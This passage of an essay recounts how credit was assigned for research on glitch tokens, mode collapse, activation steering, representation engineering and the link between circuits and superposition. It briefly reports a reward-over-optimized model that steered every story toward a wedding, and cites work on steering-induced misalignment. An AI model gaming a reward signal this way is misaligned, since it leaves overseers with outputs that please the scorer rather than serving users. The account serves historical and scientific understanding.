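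In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found similar accidents in cases where the training text is public. Several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, come from one document that repeats a very long variable name to show how long names in Java can be.

Merging also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitromeFan" and another for " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building the full name. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the shorter one almost never appears in the model's input.

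### Finding the rest

Cooper and Watkins had found their anomalous tokens while looking for something else. Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, wanted a method that would find such tokens in any open model. They worked out from the training process where under-trained tokens should be.

Each token has a row in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores. Every training step adjusts all the rows. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in about the same direction, so their rows should end up pointing the same way. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u. For a token with row e, the indicator is

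C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Say u is (−2, 2). A token with the row (−3, 2) then gets 0.02 and is a suspect, while one with the row (3, 1) gets 1.45.

Many models keep a separate matrix for the vectors that enter the first layer. If a token never occurs in the training text, its vector in that matrix gets no useful updates, and a common training rule called weight decay steadily shrinks it. In such models, a very short input vector suggests that a token was unused, so finding these tokens doesn't require a list of them.

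Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary. They wrote repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce almost any normal token with high probability, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent in all of them. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the indicators also closely matched real token counts, from unseen tokens to very common ones. When they ran the test on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and the 2 percent shortlist had included more than 90 percent of them.

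All two dozen of the open models in their main results had such tokens, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. The best evidence for the explanation comes from models that share a tokenizer:

| Model | Where its tokenizer came from | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | Taken from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
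| GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the same data as the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | Adapted from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The same vocabulary causes far more trouble in a model trained on different text, as expected if the problem is a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous example, passed the test in GPT-2, the model it was made for, but failed it in GPT-J and Phi-2. The threshold is strict, so the token may still cause problems in GPT-2, but it isn't among the worst there.

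Closed models had the problem too. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the suspect tokens. GPT-4o used a new tokenizer and had new problem tokens, including some that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

Land and Bartolo credit the forum prominently. They name the token in their title and in the first sentence of their abstract, and they cite two posts by Rumbelow and Watkins as earlier work on finding such tokens. They claim to offer the first automated and theoretically grounded methods that work across many models. They also cite a 2021 academic paper for the observation that unused rows drift together, so part of the mechanism was published before anyone asked GPT-3 to repeat the token. The token's name has stayed familiar enough that Fern (2026) used it without explanation in *A little over 2 years ago, I solved the SolidGoldMagikarp stability problem*, a social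 media post announcing a new training technique.

### "Are bugs real?"

janus's report, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, appeared on LessWrong and on the website of janus's employer, Conjecture, on November 8, 2022. It compares davinci, the original GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", davinci's answers went off in all directions. The tuned model answered again and again that there was no one answer to the question, often giving its next token a probability above 99 percent.

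janus first suspected that the model had memorized a polite formula for controversial questions. But then janus asked it for comic stories narrated by a lawyer whom a Google chatbot had hired, which OpenAI had surely not trained it on, and the narrator kept walking out just as the story got going. Random numbers were another surprise. Asked for a whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, the tuned model favored the highest number.

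People suggested to janus that tuning had merely lowered the temperature, so a user could turn it back up. janus saw little change at a temperature of 1.4 and incoherent text at 1.9. Software divides every token's score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. If there are only two tokens, one with a probability of 99 percent and the other with 1 percent, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first only to 96 percent, and 1.9 lowers it to 92 percent. But a real vocabulary also has tens of thousands of nonsensical tokens, and they gain probability too.

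In one test, janus edited an answer halfway through, inserting a claim that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and let the model continue. The model incorporated the remark, then finished with exactly the same sentence as before, that it was up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors and hadn't found any like them in davinci.

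### The wrong training method

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

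Eleven days later janus posted *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had said that text-davinci-002 wasn't trained with RLHF. OpenAI later explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. janus apologized for spreading the mistake and admitted not remembering how the assumption had become a certainty. For months janus had talked about "RLHF" behavior with dozens of people, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody had objected. No reader of the original post had challenged its title either.

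The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowed outputs, because the post also gives two examples from models that OpenAI had deliberately or accidentally pushed too far toward a high reward. One model, from an OpenAI paper on summarization, summarized every Reddit post using the same ungrammatical template. The other, which janus had heard about from Paul Christiano, was rewarded for cheerful text and steered every story toward a wedding party. In one case it couldn't do this smoothly, so it ended the story and began a new one about a wedding.

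In March 2023 a follow-up on the forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued that the supervised model was more affected than its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003. A reader who had worked with both models had the opposite impression.

### Measuring the loss

Two academic papers, from 2021 and 2022, had already reported less varied outputs after RLHF in particular settings. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) made the question a main subject. Kirk and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and compared the version after supervised fine-tuning with the version after RLHF. Each version generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and in meaning. Summaries of different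 posts were also somewhat more alike, which Kirk and colleagues call the first rigorous demonstration of that effect from RLHF specifically. A third measure, which counts how often the outputs contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did early tests on following instructions.

Kirk and colleagues cite janus twice, once for "some speculation" about the effects of RLHF on diversity and once for the hypothesis of mode collapse. The citations are fair, but their experiment is an odd test of the hypothesis. Janus's main example, text-davinci-002, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which produced more varied outputs than RLHF in their comparison. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about RLHF but doesn't explain that example.

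Later work suggests that no single stage of training is always to blame. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of wording after each stage. For stories, the score fell from 1.16 to 1.02 during supervised fine-tuning and was still 1.02 at the end of training. For one set of news summaries, it fell less at that stage, from 1.09 to 0.99, then dropped to 0.77 after direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and ended at 0.72. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Sometimes the data alone can explain the narrowing. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man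 called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Typical jokes and rivers of time

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute narrowed outputs to the people who rate the answers. If raters slightly prefer familiar text, the reward will be the answer's real merit plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the untuned model. RLHF also penalizes departures from that model with strength β. The best policy then raises each of the untuned model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, before adjusting for merit.

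In an example with invented numbers, three coffee jokes are equally good, and the untuned model tells them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, γ is 4. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 87, 11 and 2 percent, so a small bias in the raters makes two equally good jokes much rarer. The researchers tested for this bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α at about 0.6.

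Their remedy is to ask for five jokes and the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one. The theory can't easily explain janus's random numbers, though. If tuning only makes the untuned model's likeliest outputs more likely, the most common number should have been 42, not 97. OpenAI had used a different training method on that model, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that outputs can narrow in more than one way.

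Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared answers across models. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors representing the answers' meanings. In the 25 models they report in detail, answers from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026).

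The best-known example from Jiang's group has also needed some correcting. The group reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 models that Jiang's group had shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent, so there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

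Their more serious objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed the threshold two or three times as often, so some real effect remains. But Jiang's group never measured how similar human answers would be, so nobody can say how much of the similarity is specific to models. A revised version of the paper presents the two clusters more cautiously, as something visible in a two-dimensional plot.

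### Credit for a sighting

The post on strange tokens has a paper named after it, but janus has been credited less consistently. *Verbalized Sampling* cites janus first of three sources in its opening sentence. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, however, calls the loss of variety "a well-known anecdotal observation", and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk's group and a 2025 paper on the problem. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier studies of repetition within one model as small or based on artificial tasks, such as choosing random numbers.

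The names probably explain part of the difference, as they did with the logit lens. It's hard to write about SolidGoldMagikarp without pointing to the people who found it. But janus borrowed "mode collapse", which was already a standard term for image generators that keep producing the same few pictures. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the post's biggest contribution was popularizing the phrase for language models, but others can use it without citing janus.

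Competition for credit probably mattered at least as much. Nobody seems to have reported the unrepeatable words before Cooper and Watkins. But two papers had measured narrower outputs before janus wrote about them, and anyone who used the tuned models for long could notice the repetition.

Janus should still get credit for the observations despite the mistake about RLHF. They were about what text-davinci-002 wrote, anyone with an OpenAI account could repeat them, and janus had deliberately left a section of hypotheses out of the post. The mistake does limit what the post is good evidence for. *Verbalized Sampling* cites it for the claim that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse, but its only evidence for that is a published appendix and an anecdote about weddings. The post is a much better source on the attractors, because janus changed an answer in the middle and watched the model return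 to the same last sentence, while the academic studies mostly compare finished answers.

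## Activation steering and representation engineering, 2023–2026

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a steering vector to its activations while it runs. Activation patching instead replaces activations with values from another run.

In a May 2023 Alignment Forum post, Alex Turner and four colleagues described an unusually easy way to make steering vectors. That October, researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities published a much broader study and named the subject "representation engineering". Critics said Turner's post made familiar ideas look new. An academic then faulted the October paper for ignoring years of earlier research. Turner later complained that too few people cited his own research.

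### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner's group worked with the largest GPT-2. Their best-known example makes the model respond kindly to a hostile prompt:

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and save the residual stream just before layer 6.
2. Do the same with "Hate".
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, here 5.
5. Run the model on "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the result to the first few positions, then let the later layers carry on as usual.

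At each position, the edited vector is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋),

where h is the residual stream for the new prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the saved vectors for "Love" and "Hate", and c is the coefficient.

In an example with invented numbers, each vector has only two entries, one for "capitalized word" and one for affection. If "Love" gives (6, 2) and "Hate" gives (6, −2), subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4), which removes what the two words share and leaves only the affection. Multiplying this by five gives (0, 20), and adding that to a vector of (3, −1) in the new prompt gives (3, 19).

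The unmodified model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The vector directly changes only the first position or two after the start-of-text marker, around the word "I". Every prompt begins with this marker, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations there are identical for "Love" and "Hate" and cancel out. Attention heads carry the effect of the edit to later words.

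The method requires no training, so a researcher can think of two prompts and see the effect within minutes. It didn't always work. Turner's group chose the best of about three outputs for some examples in the post, and spent an hour trying and failing to find a vector that would make GPT-2 write in French. A reader then made one by combining 56 additions, taken from sentences that switch from English to French at different points. The output looked French but made little sense. Turner suspected that such a large addition had mostly overwritten the prompt.

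Another reader tested whether subtracting "Hate" was necessary. In a blind comparison, the reader judged the "Love" vector alone more loving 15 times and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector more loving 12 times. Each was more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, but had no experiment to cite. So there was little evidence that this example needed the subtraction, the most recognizable part of the method.

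### From a cheese vector to a paper

The idea came from Turner's team's study of a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes for its work on goal misgeneralization. By his own later account, in January 2023 Turner subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made the agent ignore the cheese. A similar vector attracted it to the top right corner.

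Turner then forecast a 60 percent chance that edits like this could quickly remove or change a language model's values without further training. He published the forecast in March with two updates. He had lowered the figure to 35 percent on March 4, because several other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65 percent on March 9, after new results and "learning about related work in this vein". He added that whether the technique would work well or reliably was "another question entirely". In 2024 he recalled giving a 60 percent chance that the technique would be a "big deal" for language models, a bolder prediction than the one he had published.

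The GPT-2 post followed in May. A commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind was discussing the work and couldn't understand why it wasn't on arXiv. Turner said that a version was coming, and it appeared on August 20 as "Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization". That title described how the method differed from its predecessors, but the paper is now called *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), using the name that Turner's group had coined in May for the whole field.

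A revision from October 2024 adds tests that the post lacked. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2's outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it. The "Love" minus "Hate" approach lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, though the text became less fluent. On the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

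### What other people had already tried

The post makes a narrow claim to novelty. It acknowledges that others had steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, then says, "we are the first to do so without using machine optimization". An appendix describes the earlier work.

Researchers had already used the arithmetic behind steering vectors on images. Some image generators represent each picture as a list of numbers called a latent code. In 2016 Tom White averaged the codes of smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling. Adding the resulting "smile vector" to another face's code made the face smile. It also made the face less masculine, because the women in the dataset smiled more often than the men, so White had to balance the averages by gender. Steering vectors computed from pairs of prompts can have the same problem, because they capture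 unintended differences between the prompts along with the intended ones.

The closest precedent in language models was a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, from which Turner's group took the term "steering vector". Subramani's group started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until GPT-2 produced a sentence they had chosen. They could then change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting such vectors, but they had to run a separate optimization for every new sentence.

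| Method | Date | What it changes | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile vector | 2016 | An image's latent code | Average of smiling faces minus average of others |
| Plug and Play models | 2020 | Activations | Optimization against a separate classifier as the model writes |
| Subramani's vectors | 2022 | Activations | Optimization for each target sentence |
| Task arithmetic | December 2022 | Weights | Weights after extra training minus weights before |
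| Activation addition | May 2023 | Activations | One prompt's activations minus another's |
| Inference-Time Intervention | June 2023 | Activations of selected attention heads | Statements labeled true or false |

Inference-Time Intervention, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, came out within weeks of the post. It trains probes to find the attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then shifts those heads' activations in the truthful direction throughout the answer. Turner and colleagues write that Li's group developed it independently. They note that it aims only at truthfulness and needs dozens of examples, whereas their own method needs only two prompts.

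Parallel work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, credited in the appendix, bears more directly on the claim by Turner's group to have been the first to steer a model without optimization. Merullo's group studied a vector that one layer of a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in an unrelated text turned "China" into "Beijing". The appendix describes the vector as coming from the model's own computation, not from an optimizer. Turner's group may still have been first, but only narrowly.

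### The argument under the post

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", though he later ranked RLHF above it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked whether posts like this could have more thorough sections on related work, since papers usually mention ten or more earlier works. He had spent many minutes looking for a discussion of task arithmetic before finding one sentence in a footnote.

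Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team replied that he had counted about ten works and that Hendrycks's standard was arbitrary. Hendrycks had misread the page because a stray break made the section look as if it ended after two papers. When another reader pointed this out, Hendrycks conceded the mistake but said that the papers below the break were much older and that his objection still stood.

Hendrycks asked whether adding differences between activations was much better than adding differences between weights, the method in the task arithmetic paper. That paper came from academics with no special interest in catastrophic risk. He also asked what the excitement showed about forum members' ability to notice progress that nobody posted there, if those academics had already had a similar idea.

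One commenter answered that a weight difference requires extra training on a lot of data, while an activation difference takes only one pass through the model on a few words. The commenter also pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the paper.

Hendrycks responded that a paper takes months to write, so it wasn't obvious who had been first "in all senses". He said priority usually goes by the date a standard-sized paper first appears on arXiv, and that without this rule people would start "spamming snippets before doing careful, extensive science". By this rule, activation addition dates from August rather than May, which puts it after Inference-Time Intervention.

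Habryka then cited one of Hendrycks's own papers, which gave each related work about half a sentence. Hendrycks said that the depth of comparison needed depended on how similar the works were. In another paper, his group had devoted about half the text to comparing its method with the two closest alternatives. Another commenter suggested that posting on LessWrong was more like submitting to a journal than publishing in one, so complaints about missing comparisons were part of the review.

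A second critic was blunter, calling the post hard to engage with because it might be basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, which was the critic's working assumption. The critic also said LessWrong should worry that only Hendrycks had raised the point, because other experts had given up commenting there.

Turner replied that the work was "very different from that paper" because it did not change the model's weights. He said that the post cited 14 papers and that he had written the literature review with this critic's earlier complaints about LessWrong posts in mind. He moved the footnotes into the main text, added headings and wrote a paragraph on task arithmetic. He had discussed task arithmetic two months earlier, in the post on mazes, and called the two techniques complementary.

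The second critic made a better case in a longer reply. The critic praised the post as more thorough than almost anything else on LessWrong, but concluded that Turner's group had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. In the critic's view, anyone who steers a model chooses whether to learn a direction or take a simple average, whether to edit activations or weights, and whether to work with images or text, and a new combination of these choices is still a variation on the same idea. The critic also argued that averaging is roughly one step of gradient descent.

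The last point is exactly right for a simple probe. Suppose we train a linear classifier to tell positive from negative examples, with equal numbers of each. Its weights w start at zero, and we use the standard logistic loss. If the two groups have average activations μ₊ and μ₋ and the step size is η, the first step of gradient descent changes w by

(η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋),

which points in the same direction as the difference between the averages. But the argument doesn't carry over to Subramani's method, which optimized a vector through the rest of the network to produce a particular sentence. Replacing that search with a single subtraction was a real simplification, and it also revealed something about GPT-2, because the subtraction could only work if the model already represented some concepts roughly as directions.

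The critics were right about the post's tone. Its opening limits the claim to methods without optimization, but its conclusion calls activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models", which is hard to defend given Subramani's paper. Hendrycks and the second critic also wanted an experiment comparing changing activations with changing weights, for example at reducing toxic text. The commenter who had defended the method's efficiency agreed that this would be sensible, but nobody in the thread ran the experiment.

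### What the October paper added

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues, with Hendrycks as last-listed author, published *Representation Engineering*. They set out to "identify and characterize" an emerging area and did not claim to have invented steering. They wanted to read a model's internal state as well as control it.

To read honesty, for example, researchers instruct a chat model to be honest or dishonest and record its activations on the same text under both instructions. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. They subtract the activations in each pair, then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences vary most, called the reading vector. A new text's honesty score is how far its activations extend along this vector.

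Before running principal component analysis, they reverse the sign of every other difference. Suppose the differences are (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1), and we want to find the direction they share, which is the first entry. The analysis starts by subtracting the average, here (4, 0). After that only the second entry varies, so the method returns the wrong direction. If we first reverse the second and fourth differences, we get (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1). The average is now zero, and the first entry varies most.

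They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3 percent under standard scoring. When the researchers instead used the models' activations to judge which answer was most truthful, the average rose to between 56.8 and 60.7 percent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They concluded that the models often represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one.

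Zou and colleagues compared four control methods on the same questions. The simplest adds the reading vector. The second uses a "contrast vector" specific to each question: the researchers run the model once with instructions to answer truthfully and once with instructions to answer untruthfully, then use the difference. This takes more than three times as much computation. To avoid the extra computation, they also trained small additional matrices that make the model produce similarly shifted activations by itself, which they call representation tuning. The fourth method is a variant of activation addition, which they report beat the original.

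| Method | Correct, 7 billion parameters | Correct, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Representation tuning | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9 to 54.0, comes from the contrast vector, which is closer to Turner's method, activation addition, than the reading vector is. Activation addition and the contrast vector both subtract one prompt's activations from another's, but the contrast vector repeats this for every question and at successive layers. The reading vector, which uses many examples, beat activation addition by only 0.4 points on the smaller model.

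The range of tests was also new. Turner's group had mostly changed topics and moods, while Zou's group also worked on honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias, factual knowledge and memorized text. In one experiment, they tuned the smaller model to be less immoral and less power-seeking and had it play text-based adventure games. Its immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its average reward in the games hardly changed.

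### Hendrycks's group faces the same complaint

Zou's group credited Turner. The March 2025 version of the paper describes activation addition as "the culmination of a series of blog posts" and cites four of Turner's posts along with the arXiv paper on the method. The introduction contrasts the group's approach with "activation engineering", Turner's term, and the main control experiment includes his method by name.

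The paper gives less credit to Turner's predecessors. Its related work section covers word vectors, image generators, probes and fact editing, but it doesn't mention Subramani's group, the Plug and Play models or task arithmetic. The argument in May had started because this same work was barely mentioned. The paper also leaves out the causal experiments that Vig's and Geiger's groups had been running on language models since 2020.

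Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel and a founder of the main academic workshop on interpreting language models, complained about this on social media in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he welcomed "important work" from Zou and Hendrycks but said it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. The related work section in the 2025 version cites Belinkov's own review of probing and may be fuller than the one he read, but the omissions above suggest that his criticism was fair. Hendrycks had made almost the same complaint to a forum team five months before his own paper came out, and in 2024 he and Zou complained again, in a dispute over a forum post about how models refuse requests.

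The popular blogger Scott Alexander wrote enthusiastically about the paper. In early 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, responded in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that Alexander had greatly overstated what the paper added to existing methods. Alexander had compared the paper's method with searching for individual neurons, but Greenblatt thought the natural comparison was with a linear probe, which researchers had used for years. He thought an ordinary probe would probably detect lying about as well.

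One of the paper's experiments supports this. Zou's group compared several ways to find a direction for how desirable a situation is. A logistic regression probe detected desirability most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed the model's behavior. The difference between the averages of the two classes did best overall. Greenblatt considered using that difference equivalent to activation addition, and assumed that the difference was already well known as a way to build classifiers.

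Greenblatt was not defending Turner's priority, and still thought the paper was useful for its framing and for using reading and control to check each other. But popular writing like Alexander's can shift credit even when no one in the field has miscited anything. Zou's group described its subject as an emerging area, but a reader who first read about it in a blog post could easily think the group had invented it.

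### Turner asks for citations

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the bridge, then turned that feature up. The demonstration became very popular, and Turner wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to "claim the points I earned here".

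He called himself "extremely prescient", citing the forecast he had made after seeing the cheese vector work on a few mazes. He said his papers on mazes and GPT-2 were "under-cited/-credited" in a growing field, asked people to cite them where appropriate, and supplied bibliography entries. One reader replied that this seemed right.

The forecast is good evidence that Turner saw early that the method might carry over to language models. It has less bearing on Golden Gate Claude, because Anthropic took its direction from a trained dictionary rather than a pair of prompts. Recent papers cite Turner's GPT-2 work fairly regularly, but they cite the earlier maze experiment much less often.

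### Two names for one method

Two surveys published in 2025 both claim to be the first on the subject. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), including David Krueger, who had urged forum researchers to publish, reviewed more than 130 papers. They credit the initial work to Turner's and Li's groups but prefer the name that Zou's group chose. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call Zou's technique for reading concepts "foundational". They also say that researchers developed the common framework "in parallel", and list activation addition, Inference-Time Intervention, Zou's methods and a later refinement of Turner's method.

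Turner's and Li's work came out within weeks of each other, so "in parallel" is accurate for them, but it is misleading for Zou's group, which published five months after Turner's post and used its method as a baseline. Turner and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2024 revision, where they call Li's work independent and write that Zou's "followed our work".

The surveys' bibliographies can also mislead readers about which paper came first. Wehner and colleagues date Zou's paper 2023 but cite a revised version of Turner's, which they date 2024. A reader going by the years alone would wrongly place Zou's first.

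More recent papers agree on most of the names but give them different roles:

- *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) credits Turner's group with introducing "foundational activation steering" and doesn't mention Subramani in its account of the method's origins. It also credits the later refinement, which averages over many pairs of prompts, to the wrong researchers. Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, was that paper's first author.
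- *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) treats Subramani's and Li's work as early foundations that Turner's and Zou's groups later "formalized", although Turner's post came out before Li's paper.
- *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) cites Turner for adding vectors and Zou for the broader framing. *REVEAL* (2026) similarly says that Zou's framework "systematizes" the field.
- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has the longest lineage, from the Plug and Play models through Subramani and Turner to Li and Zou.

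Five papers are too few to show how the whole field assigns credit, but a rough division recurs in these, which cite Turner for the operation and Zou for the framework. Both groups coined a name, which probably helped both keep their citations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the names as synonyms, citing Turner for "Activation Engineering" and Zou for "also called Representation Engineering".

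Wehner and colleagues chose the second name because "activation engineering" suggests that researchers edit only activations, and their survey also covers methods that change weights. The two kinds of method can be hard to separate. Many layers end by adding a fixed vector of learned numbers, the bias, to their output. Adding the same steering vector at every position has the same effect as changing that bias, which is one of the model's weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* likewise describes task arithmetic as finding steering vectors "in weight space". Hendrycks and the second critic lost the 2023 argument about whether the post's method was the same as task arithmetic, but later researchers have largely accepted their view that the two belong to one family.

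## The charge that forum researchers rediscovered academic work, 2023–2026

The complaints about steering vectors were part of a wider argument that had started a few months earlier. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who posts as scasper, published *EIS V: Blind Spots In AI Safety Interpretability Research* on the Alignment Forum. He accused interpretability researchers in AI safety of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research.

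Casper described a small community held together by friendships and the forum. He had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature, and some spoke a little scornfully of "traditional interpretability". In a survey he had helped to write, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, the community's favorite topic, and only four drew substantially on the community's work. Those figures suggest that the community was missing a lot, but they don't show that it was repeating existing work. Casper based that charge on a series of comparisons.

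### Circuits and program synthesis

A circuit is a group of network parts that together carry out a task. Researchers guess what algorithm the parts implement and test the guess, perhaps with causal scrubbing. Casper thought that making the guess was the hard part and that it amounted to program synthesis. In program synthesis, software searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a list of inputs and the outputs they should produce. If researchers work from the network's weights, making the guess is more like translating between programming languages. Computer scientists had written textbooks on both problems and still couldn't solve large cases.

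The earlier explanation of interchange interventions used a network that adds three numbers. The programs (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) always give the same answer, so a synthesizer that sees only inputs and outputs could return either, but someone studying the circuit wants to know which partial sum the network stores. Program translation is closer to studying a circuit than synthesis is, though Casper acknowledged that translation normally starts from readable code, which a network doesn't have.

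One commenter thought the connection was possible but "far from obvious", and considered "reinventing" far too strong a word. Another noted that Olah and Nanda had already compared interpretability to reverse engineering compiled software. Casper replied that their posts offered analogies but no methods. Anthropic's 2021 definition of mechanistic interpretability, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, makes the same comparison.

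His practical advice to automate the guessing has held up better than the charge of reinvention. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents an automatic method for turning simple algorithms learned by networks into Python code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to help search for programs that approximate what individual attention heads do. When the researchers replaced some of the heads with these programs, the behavior of the model they were studying didn't change much. They call this an "alternative approach" to interpretability, so even in 2026 circuit researchers did not routinely use program synthesis.

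### Superposition and entanglement

In the longest comparison, Casper concluded that two groups were studying the same problems under different names. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described networks whose neurons "entangle" separate causes of variation in the data, such as an object's rotation and the lighting. Many researchers have since tried to train networks that keep these causes apart. In 2017 and 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. By 2020 they were calling such neurons polysemantic and using the word "superposition". Casper found only one mention of entanglement in the two papers, without a citation.

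Two features in a plane are enough to show how these ideas differ. Suppose the direction for "round" is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for "red" is (0.71, −0.71). The features are entangled and both neurons are polysemantic, because each neuron responds to both features. But the two directions are at right angles. A round red object gives the activation (1.42, 0), and multiplying it by each feature's direction returns that feature's full strength of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. No rotation could do that for the three features in the earlier example of superposition, where reading two features together returned only half their strength.

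Superposition therefore implies that some neurons are mixed, but mixed neurons can also occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* draws the same distinction and adds that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more than enough dimensions for their features. The distinction affects the choice of method because principal components analysis and similar techniques return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so recovering the features of a network in superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement is difficult, since researchers who attempt it often assume that a few important causes explain the data.

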